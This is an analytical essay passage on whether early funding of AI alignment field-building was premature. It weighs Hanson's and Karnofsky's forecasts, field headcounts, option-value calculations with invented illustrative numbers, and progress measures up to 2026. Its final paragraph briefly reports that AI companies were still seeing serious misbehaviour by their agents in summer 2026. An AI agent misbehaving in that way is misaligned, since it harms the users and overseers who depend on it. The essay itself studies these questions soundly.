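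More exactly, he said, a supporter of field-building has to show that the time it takes to build the field roughly matches the time until people need it. If the two differ by a factor of ten or a thousand, he said, building the field now is crazy.

The test is a ratio:

time available / lead time

If a field takes 30 years to build, the ratio of time available to time needed was about 32 in the year 1000 for the atomic bomb, which was 945 years away. Hanson expected AI to take at least a century and perhaps several, which gives a ratio of 3.3 for one century and 10 for three. If AI arrives in 20 years, the ratio is 0.67, and a funder who starts now is already too late to build the field in time.

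Hanson's principle is therefore sound, but his example exaggerates the case against alignment research. By his own shortest forecast, the field was early by a factor of about three, not thirty. That still isn't a close match, and someone confident in a forecast of a century could reasonably wait another seventy years.

The example also combines a very long wait with almost complete ignorance. In the year 1000 nobody knew that atoms had nuclei, and Europe had no universities. Nobody could have given a student a concrete problem in nuclear safety to practise on, so the field-building argument would have failed even if the bomb had been thirty years away. In 2016, students could at least experiment with machines that learned from rewards.

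Starting a field much too early also adds training costs. Someone who finishes training at 25 and retires at 65 can work for 40 years, so a field that starts more than 40 years before it is needed must pay to train replacements for all its first members. At $150,000 per person per year, a field of 50 people costs $7.5 million a year, or $300 million over 40 years. That is a lot to spend on readiness that nobody uses, though a foundation with billions could afford it.

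Hanson's test is easiest to apply when people know roughly when they will need the field. But Karnofsky and Dewey thought AI might arrive within 20 years or take more than a century, which makes the ratio very uncertain too.

### Counting the people

The field had between 35 and 50 times as many people in 2025 as in 2015. AI Impacts estimates that the field spent $3.28 million in 2015, which would have paid for about 22 people at $150,000 each. One person who was around at the time puts the number at 30 at most. By 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations concerned with AI safety, about 600 of them in technical research and 500 in policy, governance or advocacy.

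The 2025 figure is an estimate from websites, staff profiles and published work. It leaves out many university researchers who do relevant work under a different label. It also undercounts some groups, such as Russell's centre at Berkeley, which is listed with 10 people although a member thought 18 was closer. Other entries are too high, such as a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people, where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. The 2025 total also covers a wider range of work than the 2015 spending figures.

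Comparing staff numbers at a single company avoids some of these problems. AI Impacts estimated that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time technical safety researchers at the end of 2016. DeepMind had 30 or more in 2025.

Early funding may deserve only a small part of the credit for the field's growth, because most of it came late. The field had about 400 people in 2022 and nearly tripled in the next three years. Roughly three-quarters of the technical researchers in 2025 worked at organisations founded in 2021 or later, and some of the largest groups belonged to governments or to companies that sell AI. Britain's AI Security Institute had about 75 technical and policy staff. Governments probably hired these people more because of ChatGPT and its rivals than because of any foundation's work.

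The estimated effect of early grants varies widely with what is assumed about later growth. Suppose the grants doubled the field from 22 people to 44. At one extreme, every member of a field attracts others at a constant rate, as in Ord's argument for early growth. The field then stays twice as large as it would have been, and the grants account for about 550 of the 1,100 people. At the other extreme, the later growth would have happened anyway, and the grants account for the original 22 extra people and whatever those people did better than newcomers could have.

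The field-building reply depends partly on whether early members of the field trained or led later ones. Paul Christiano, for example, who helped develop learning from human preferences, founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. Its evaluation group later became METR, an independent organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems and employed about 31 people in 2025. MATS, the training programme that began as a student project, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations. But a programme that selects people who already want to work on AI safety would see many of them enter the field even if it taught them nothing.

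AI Impacts described how smaller grants could train researchers for larger institutions. It expected that researchers trained on the Future of Life Institute's first projects would become available to new centres at Berkeley and elsewhere when those projects ended in 2017. It also warned that slow hiring might limit how much those centres could spend. If so, the field lacked people as much as money, as supporters of field-building had argued.

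Dewey chose the growth of the field as a measure of progress because nobody can repeat the arrival of AI to see which interventions work. He acknowledged that growth might not be the right aim. It is also a flawed measure of a funder's success because the field grows whenever the public becomes more afraid of AI. The 1,100 people in the field are still few compared with the staff of the companies they study. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

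### Paying to keep a choice open

A funder who doesn't know when AI will arrive can pay for a small field now and decide later whether to expand it. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". The small field has option value only if what the funder learns later could change the decision, and if the choice to expand would be worse or unavailable without the early funding.

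Neither Karnofsky's May 2016 post nor Dewey's talk uses the term "option value". Karnofsky wrote of laying "the groundwork for an uncertain future" and preferred work that was "robustly likely to be useful". Robustness is slightly different from option value, because a robust investment pays off in many possible futures, while an option may pay off in only one, as long as the owner can abandon it at little loss in the others. Describing early alignment grants as buying an option is therefore a reconstruction of the funders' reasoning, though it fits what they did quite well.

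The argument has two stages. Suppose a funder can keep 20 trained researchers for ten years at a cost of $30 million. It will then learn whether AI is near, which it thinks has a 20% chance of being true. If AI is near, the funder can spend another $200 million on a large effort. If not, the funder stops. If the large effort succeeded, it would do as much good as giving $10 billion to the best ordinary charities today.

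The trained group matters because it can teach newcomers and tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose the large effort has a 10% chance of success with the group and a 4% chance without it. The expected value of each plan is

p × (s × V − E) − C

where *p* is the chance that AI is near, *s* the chance that the large effort succeeds, *V* the value of success, *E* the cost of the expansion and *C* the cost of keeping the early group. In millions of dollars:

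| | With the early group | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of the large effort (s × V) | 1,000 | 400 |
| After the cost of expansion | 800 | 200 |
| Multiplied by the 20% chance that AI is near | 160 | 40 |
| After the cost of the early group | 130 | 40 |

Keeping the group is better by $90 million. It would be worth the cost whenever the chance that AI is near exceeds 5%, even though the funder would usually dismiss the researchers without having needed them.

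If the funder had to commit today to both payments, the plan with the group would lose $30 million on average. Because the funder can wait for the news before deciding whether to stop, the plan is worth $130 million. Hanson also wanted to wait for better information. The plan differs from his advice mainly in paying for a group of people during the wait, and he himself accepted a group of ten to a hundred.

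All the numbers are invented, and the most important is the gap between 10% and 4%. If an effort that started from nothing had a 9% chance of success, the group would raise the expected benefit by only $20 million, less than it costs. The gap must be at least 1.5 percentage points for the plan to cover its cost.

The size of the gap depends on how quickly a field can grow once money is available. From 2022 to 2025 the number of people in AI safety grew by about 40% a year. At that rate a field takes seven years to grow from two people to twenty, so a funder who already has twenty is seven years ahead. If only ten years remain, that is most of the time available. Teaching might grow a field faster. In the summer of 2022 MATS had about six mentors for 31 fellows. If each fellow could teach five more people after two years, a field could grow tenfold in about two and a half years, and a late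 starter would lose much less.

The example also assumes that the funder recognises the news. If it notices only half of the cases in which AI is near, the advantage of keeping the group falls from $90 million to $30 million. This is a real danger, since Open Philanthropy later admitted it was slow to notice when technical research was becoming more productive. A trained group might help by telling the funder what to look for.

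Neoliberalism is an example of such an option proving useful. Friedrich Hayek and his allies spent about three decades developing their ideas while governments favoured rival ones. When inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s and discredited the rival ideas, the neoliberals had economists, research institutes and policies ready. Muehlhauser warns that this account understates the role of luck and of support from big business, which stood to gain from the policies. Alignment researchers had no comparable sponsor in 2016.

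### When money is the more flexible asset

A sceptic can use the same reasoning to recommend saving. Trained alignment researchers keep open the choice to expand alignment research. Money also keeps that choice open, though less effectively, and it can be spent on vaccines, mosquito nets or something not yet thought of. If it becomes clear in ten years that AI is far off, a funder who saved still has $30 million, while one who paid for the early group has researchers who need other work.

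Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, examined this choice for all of Open Philanthropy's giving. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money, could give it to proven charities immediately or save it. To compare the two, he asked how much good the "last dollar" would do, meaning the saved money the foundation would spend when it had almost run out.

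A year earlier, the organisation had assumed that the last dollar would do about as much good as a cash transfer to someone extremely poor. By December 2016 Karnofsky guessed that the last dollar would do more good than a gift made then to GiveWell's top charities, which GiveWell estimated did three to seven times as much good as cash transfers. He called the guess very tentative and unstable.

He gave a rough calculation to explain it. He imagined four discoveries that might each reveal a way to spend billions of dollars five times as well as on the top charities:

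- People who haven't been born yet deserve much more weight.
- Animals deserve much more weight.
- A cause such as AI risk or pandemic preparedness can use far more money than it could in 2016.
- Something else turns up that nobody expected.

If each has an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

Even if saved money did no good in the other cases, its expected value would be 0.34 × 5, or about 1.7 times that of the top charities. This is an option-value argument for saving, and one of its four parts is that funders might need the money later for AI risk.

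In the two-stage example, if saved money will do 1.7 times as much good as money given today, both the $30 million and the later $200 million have better alternative uses, but the plan with the early group still comes out ahead by about $69 million. If saved money will do more than about 2.9 times as much good, the funder should drop the plan and save the money. Hanson's advice to save would then be right for a funder with other causes to choose from, even if he was wrong about how soon AI would arrive.

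In the December post, Karnofsky uses the term "option value" for one benefit of working on several causes at once. Open Philanthropy's own knowledge and staff, rather than a group of alignment researchers, would leave it better placed to increase its giving later in whichever causes it came to favour. In the same post, however, he said that Open Philanthropy was trying to lay the groundwork for a larger group of people and organisations working on AI, and that billions of dollars' worth of opportunities might appear if transformative AI came to look imminent. This is close in substance to the two-stage example.

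The funder supported the early field while keeping the option to spend heavily later. It set a budget of 5% of its available capital for the year. Its grants came to more than $100 million, well below that limit, so its capital must have been above $2 billion. The roughly $11 million it gave for AI risk was at most about half a percent of that capital, and so barely reduced what it could spend later.

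Senior staff time was scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy. In his May post, Karnofsky admitted that few AI grants were ready to make and that finding them would take a lot of work. The case for saving applied less to staff time, which cannot earn interest. But starting early took that time away from other causes, which was probably a greater loss than the money.

Stopping may also be harder than the example suggests. Karnofsky wanted to avoid sudden changes, because researchers and other donors plan around a large funder. If his views turned against a cause, he would hold its budget steady for some time and then reduce it on a schedule. If the funder in the example kept paying the early group for three years after learning that AI is far off, it would spend another $9 million in 80% of cases, or about $7 million on average, which wouldn't change the decision. The researchers could lose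 much more, since they would have spent ten years on a specialism that their main employer no longer wants.

### Training people on the wrong problems

A field's first members choose its questions, write its textbooks and train its teachers. If they choose badly, later members may inherit the mistake. Bioethics shows how this can happen. Many of its early scholars were theologians and philosophers, who tended to be more cautious about new medical techniques than doctors were and less inclined to judge an action by its results. They influenced laws and court decisions in the 1970s and 1980s that still have a large effect, although bioethicists today hold more varied views.

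Teaching strengthened the early bioethicists' influence. When American medical schools began to require ethics courses, there were few other textbooks, so many adopted their *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, and generations of doctors learned to discuss ethics in its terms. People debate whether this was good, but it shows that arriving first can give a small group lasting influence. For a funder, this supports starting early if the group's ideas are roughly right, but it is a serious objection if they aren't.

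The conservative legal movement in the United States did correct an early mistake. Its first law firms were organised by region and depended on local businessmen, who abandoned their principles when these conflicted with profit. A 1980 report by Michael Horowitz criticised almost everything the movement had built in the law, and by the 1990s the movement's funders had moved their money to organisations with a different approach. But the political scientist Steven Teles, whose history of the movement Muehlhauser relied on, found that the change came from new organisations and that the old ones adapted much later, if at all.

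Alignment research seems to have followed a similar course and moved on from its first set of problems. In 2014 nearly all of its technical work took place at MIRI, whose agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, according to AI Impacts. By 2025 only about 8 of the 600 technical researchers worked at organisations devoted to MIRI's kind of theory.

This eases the worry about lock-in but raises a problem for the field-building argument. If newcomers with other methods replaced the early researchers, a funder could have waited for the newcomers. Early researchers who did shape the newcomers' work could also have misled them. Field-building works best when the first members teach others how to do good research and are willing to give up their own methods. A funder can encourage this by supporting several approaches and by training people in ordinary machine-learning departments, where their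 skills will be useful even if the first problems are not.

Open Philanthropy's academic grants mostly fit that description. Dewey planned fellowships for machine learning students, who would be free to explore many problems early in their careers. The grants also brought in researchers from machine learning, the neighbouring field, whereas advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had failed to bring in researchers from theirs. Karnofsky had worried that pushing particular lines of research without the support of leading AI researchers would make people take the subject less seriously. Dewey reported that, by 2017, it had been easier than expected to find questions that both the funder and the researchers thought worth studying.

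## The lead times each side assumed

Anyone who calls alignment research premature has to estimate both the time available and the lead time the research requires. A field that takes forty years to grow, as the field of law and economics did, would be ready well before AI that arrives in 2150 but not in time for AI that arrives in 2040. The main participants all gave at least a rough figure for the time available, but none said how many years the work would take.

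| Who | Date and source | Time until advanced AI | Lead time for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | July 2014, essay on timing | Even chance by 2040 (all experts surveyed) or 2050 (leading AI researchers) | Not stated; his business examples of work in stages lasted a couple of years at most |
| Ng | February 2015, interview in Splinter | Perhaps hundreds of years, perhaps thousands | Not stated |
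| Cotton-Barratt | 2015, report | Possibly within 20 years ("soon"), more probably in 20 to 70 | Not stated; recruiting "could take decades to pay off" |
| Karnofsky | May 2016, post | At least 10% within 20 years, yet "quite plausibly more than 100 years away" | Not stated; growth of fields "necessarily slow" |
| Hanson | September 2019, interview with AI Impacts | At least a century, perhaps several | Not stated; should roughly match the time available |

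These forecasts are about different events. Ng was talking about AI that might "turn evil", Karnofsky about transformative AI, and the others about roughly human-level AI.

Asya Bergal, who interviewed Hanson for AI Impacts, asked him twice how many years ahead people should start. He first answered with a number of people, then distinguished fixing concrete problems from thinking about problems in general. Hanson's longer timelines explain much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk, as Bergal (2019) wrote two months after the interview, but a forecast of a century makes the work premature only if the work takes much less than a century. Wei Dai thought the philosophical part alone might take that long, in which case even Hanson's forecast left no time to spare.

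Some of the others implied a lead time. Karnofsky called a deadline twenty years away "urgent", so he presumably thought the work could take about that long. Ord advised putting off most of the research for a decade, so he must have thought people could still finish it by about 2040 or 2050.

### When work is premature

Call the time available *T* and the lead time *L*. Work is premature if *T* is longer than *L*. Since nobody knew either number, what matters is the chance that there is no time to spare:

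P(T ≤ L)

If alignment research needs a lead time of twenty years, the relevant figure is the chance that advanced AI arrives within twenty years. Karnofsky held with "moderate robustness" that this chance was at least 10%, and he was more confident that it was at least 1%. The median estimate of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues placed about 18% of the probability for the next seventy years in the first twenty. Ng would have put the chance near zero. If the lead time is thirty years, the experts in the survey Ord used would have put the chance of arrival within that period above one half, because their median date was 26 years away.

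Most of the people who paid for alignment research or argued for it expected AI to take decades to arrive, as most sceptics did. Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought late arrival much more likely than early arrival. The two sides disagreed about the small chance that it would come early and about how long the preparation would take.

The test also shows which dates make waiting costly. If AI arrives in five years and the work takes twenty, the work will be unfinished whether it starts today or in a decade. A delay of *w* years makes the difference between finishing and not finishing when AI arrives in the period just after the work could have been ready:

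P(L < T ≤ L + w)

If alignment research has a lead time of twenty years, someone who waits ten years to start should worry most about AI that arrives between twenty and thirty years from now, when work begun today would be finished but theirs would not. Cotton-Barratt still valued unfinished work because it may help if AI arrives sooner.

Hanson could reply that the lead time *L* is not fixed, since better information should shorten the work. But each year of waiting delays the finish unless it shortens the work by at least a year. If the work takes twenty years when started now and fifteen when started in ten years, waiting saves five years of work but delays the finish by five years.

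The more an early start costs, the higher the chance of being late must be to justify it. Ten years at the field's 2016 rate of spending would have cost about $66 million. If being ready in time were worth $10 billion, a funder should have been willing to spend that $66 million to remove a 0.7% chance of being late. Someone who doubted that early work would bring readiness any closer would have needed a higher chance to justify the same spending.

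### Two forecasters with the same average

Hanson gave AI Impacts an example in which human-level AI takes 200 years on average. In the lumpiest case, it depends on a single discovery that is equally likely to come in any year, so each year has a chance of 1 in 200. He granted that half a percent next year was "pretty high" and a reason to do something. The chance over twenty years is

1 − 0.995^20 = 9.5%

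This is almost exactly Karnofsky's figure, so someone who thought AI was two centuries away on average could have agreed with him about the next twenty years.

In Hanson's smooth case, AI arrives through a great many small advances that take 200 years in total, give or take 10%. If that 10% is one standard deviation, arrival within twenty years is nine standard deviations below the average, so its chance is practically zero.

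Most views fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose AI requires several equally hard discoveries, one after another, each of which could come at any time once the one before it is made, and suppose the average total is always 200 years:

| Discoveries needed | Typical spread around 200 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 9.5% | 22% |
| 2 | 141 years | 1.8% | 9% |
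| 3 | 115 years | 0.4% | 4% |
| 5 | 89 years | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 20 years | practically zero | practically zero |

If a second discovery is also necessary, the chance of arrival within twenty years falls to less than a fifth of what it is with one. This lowers the early risk more than halving the average raises it. With two discoveries and an average of 100 years, the chance within twenty years is about 6%, still lower than with one discovery and an average of 200. Hanson and Karnofsky could have agreed on the average and still disagreed about whether to start, because they disagreed about how lumpy progress would be.

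Smooth progress rules out an early date only for someone who also knows how far there is to go. A forecaster could be sure that progress is smooth and still give a 90% chance that AI is about 220 years away and a 10% chance that it is 15 years away. Her average would be about 200 years, but her chance of AI within twenty years would be 10%. Hanson acknowledged that someone with no idea how close AI was would treat its date as nearly random, but he answered that people could roughly tell they were not close.

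### How Hanson judged the distance

His evidence on distance came from people who had worked on AI for a long time. In 2012 Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that the part of the field he knew best had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *N* years and keeps the same pace, the time remaining is

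N × (1 − f) / f

For *N* = 20, this gives 180 years at 10% and 380 years at 5%. Hanson asked other veterans of the field the same question, and AI Impacts later calculated a typical answer of 372 years from their replies.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the method to a larger sample, the 2016 survey of AI researchers, and got a very different answer of 36 years. The answers of respondents with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years, which partly supports Hanson's preference for experienced people. But 67% of respondents to the larger survey thought progress was speeding up, compared with 44% of those Hanson asked, and acceleration greatly shortens the estimate. If a field has covered 10% of the distance in twenty years, it needs another 180 years at a constant pace, but fewer than 50 if its pace then doubles every twenty years.

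Hanson distrusted surveys that ask for a date. He told AI Impacts that people rely on simple theories when they think about something distant and abstract, and neglect messy details they would notice in something close. He argued that a researcher asked about AI in general will say fifty years, but the same researcher knows which obstacles in her own area have resisted everyone for twenty years. He also pointed out that survey answers change with the wording. In 2023, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but not until 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. That gap supports his distrust, but it is no reason to think the later date is correct.

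### Earlier booms and the case for smooth progress

Hanson based his case for smooth progress on citations, locomotives and the history of AI. He recalled excitement about AI in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, each time because of demonstrations that did something new. His 2017 post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, mentions a burst of concern about automation every decade or two for at least a century. He had been caught up in one himself. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about the latest demonstrations, concluded that machines would soon outthink people, and left for Silicon Valley, where he spent nine years in AI research.

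The failed booms are a good reason for caution, but they don't make the chance of an early date negligible. Hanson later wrote that such demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to forecast something that has never happened, the chance of a first success after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2). If the seven decades from the 1950s to the 2010s count as one failure each, the chance that the next boom succeeds is 1 in 9, or 11%. The rule treats all booms as alike. Hanson thought this was roughly true, but a believer in the current boom would reject it.

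Citations are a weaker guide because they record what academics find useful in one another's papers, and companies keep some of their most valuable research secret. Yudkowsky had complained that nothing short of the end of the world would change Hanson's mind, but in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson offered two possible signs that would. One was two big jumps in a row, and the other was citations in recent machine learning being distributed much more unevenly than in other fields.

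### Measured progress since 2022

Most of the evidence since 2022 supports Hanson's view that progress would be smooth but counts against his view of how fast it would be. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin reviews the main measures of progress. He most trusts an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from about 40 tests. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024. Since September 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before they answer, it has risen two to three times as fast. Wiblin adds that other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration.

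METR, the testing organisation, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the programming tasks that a model completes half the time. Until mid-2024 this task length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Since then it has doubled every four months, or grown eightfold a year. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR's tests were no longer hard enough to measure them properly.

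Neither measure shows one project leaving the rest of the world behind, as foom would require. Wiblin could find no new idea behind the much better AI agents of late 2025. As far as he could tell, nobody had achieved the major change in architecture, or the ability to keep learning while working, that many commentators had said agents would need. Companies had used more data, more computing power and more reinforcement learning, and the models had become less likely to fail at each step of a long task.

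That explanation shows how gradual improvement can look abrupt to users. A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task in 37% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time will complete it in 90%. The change at each step is less than one percentage point, but only the second model is reliable enough to be useful. Someone who follows Hanson's advice and waits for AI to become useful may therefore get less warning than the smooth underlying trend suggests.

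Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Hanson had relied on experienced researchers to judge how far off human-level AI was, and Karpathy, one such researcher, changed his mind within two months, although he was judging programming tools rather than human-level AI.

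Wiblin gives several reasons for caution about METR's chart. Programming is probably what AI does best, because a computer can check the result and companies can train on it. The people who set METR's times were new to the software, and someone who already knew it might sometimes need a tenth as long. When models score 50% on a set of tasks, METR's rule of thumb is that they always complete about a third of them, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest, so repeated attempts cannot replace a human worker.

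Another of Hanson's measures, AI's share of the economy, has moved quickly. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he put it at less than 5%. He later said that the time to worry would come when AI earned a large share of what the world pays for work, a share he described as very low and rising very slowly. Wiblin reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% in the first half of 2026 and was on course for $200 billion a year by December. That would be about 0.2% of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. Revenue would have to grow thirtyfold to reach 5%, which would take about five years if it doubled every year.

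During the deep learning boom, Hanson's *This AI boom will also bust* compared AI to an innovation in pipes that helps only the largest ones, though most of the value of pipes comes from many small uses. Millions of people now use language models for small jobs, so the comparison has held up poorly. A bust could still come. Wiblin estimates that the companies building data centres need about $600 billion a year in revenue to justify their 2026 spending.

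### Forecasts in 2026

Current forecasts for AGI run from the late 2020s to the middle of the century, with some well beyond it. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, had a superhuman programmer arriving about a year and a half earlier than even its own writers expected. Ord gave an even chance of a demanding kind of transformative AI by 2038, and AI researchers in the latest survey gave 2042. Researchers surveyed in 2023 also saw a substantial chance, 10%, that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

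Forecasts became shorter in early 2025 and longer again later that year. The newsletter version of the January episode, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, gives one reason for the second change. It attributes more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to the extra time they spent thinking, a gain that companies could not repeat without many more chips. By July, Wiblin had listed evidence that thinking time mattered less than people believed. A funder who changed plans with each of these shifts would have reversed them twice in about a year.

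People still disagree about whether present systems are close to AGI. Wiblin thinks one of the main open questions is why AI does so much better at clean, well-specified tasks than at messy ones. Researchers have tried to measure the difference by having models run simulated vending machines, organise live events, and manage a real café and shop. The models still struggle with this kind of work. If the messy part of AI research proves just as hard for them, models could write nearly all the code at an AI company for years without replacing its researchers.

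Some of the slowest forecasts concern the effects of AI rather than its abilities. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their argument, says that slow forecasts are not as slow as they used to be. A sceptic who now expects to wait two or three decades is predicting a date close to the one on which Ord based his advice in 2014.

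The earliest dates still matter to people who accept a wide range of them. A commenter on Ord's 2026 essay agreed with much of it but argued that most people should still concentrate on early arrival. The commenter shared some of Cotton-Barratt's reasons, but also thought an early arrival would be more dangerous and expected people to think better about a near, concrete problem than about a distant one. Hanson had used the same psychological difference to question surveys.

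### What Hanson and Karnofsky said later

Hanson's estimate has become somewhat shorter. His 2012 figures implied roughly two to four centuries, and in 2019 he spoke of at least one century. He gave a median date of about 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, when the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. He was "pretty sure" human-level AI would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. He also thought computer emulations of human brains were slightly more likely than language models to reach that level first.

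If Hanson wrote this around 2022, his median estimate was about 128 years away. Assuming an equal chance every year, that would imply a 15% chance within thirty years, so his confidence again depended on fairly smooth progress. He continued to defend his position after ChatGPT's release. In *AI risk, again*, written in March 2023, he said that such models had "spooked a great many" (Hanson, 2023).

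He predicted that once human-level AI was as cheap to hire as people, the world economy could double every few months instead of every fifteen years, because factories could then make everything they need to build more factories. If it doubled every three months, it would double sixty times in the fifteen years a research field might take to grow. People following his advice therefore could not wait until human-level AI arrived to start building the field.

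Karnofsky kept his lower bound from 2016 and added later dates. His 2021 series of essays on the "most important century" gave more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The 2036 forecast now covered fifteen years instead of twenty, so a 10% chance spread evenly came to about 0.7% a year, up from 0.5%. In 2022 he wrote about how a company might align transformative AI if it expected to build it within a year.

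In October 2024, Open Philanthropy still listed the 2016 forecast among its key writings, and noted that many experts now thought transformative AI might come earlier than previously expected. It said it had no institutional view because its staff often disagreed.

### Which assumptions have held up

Ng's "hundreds of years" looks much too confident, though nothing has strictly refuted it. He based it on the poor quality of machine translation in 2015, but language models now often rival professional translators between major languages such as English and Chinese. The models still need vastly more text than a person does, so he may have been right that people learn differently. His mistake was to assume that machines would have to learn as people do in order to translate as well.

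Hanson's belief that progress was not accelerating also looks wrong, at least since 2024. His belief in smooth progress has held up better, because several companies have improved quickly and at a similar pace. But his argument also depended on AI being far away, and smooth progress was never evidence for that. His forecast for the next thirty years remains untested, and he could still win his bet.

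Karnofsky's forecast is hard to prove wrong because it left up to a 90% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2036, when his twenty years end. Progress since 2016 makes his 10% look reasonable or too low, as does the record of at least one person who took early dates seriously. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, checked it and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". People remember this forecast because it did well, so it shows that useful foresight was possible but doesn't show that it was common.

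The lead time is still unknown, but at the level of effort the field received, it is more than twelve years. MIRI published its first technical agenda in 2014, and AI companies were still reporting serious misbehaviour by their agents in the summer of 2026. More money or better systems to study might have sped up the work. If Ord's even chance by 2038 is right, someone who started in 2014 had about 24 years, half of which have passed.
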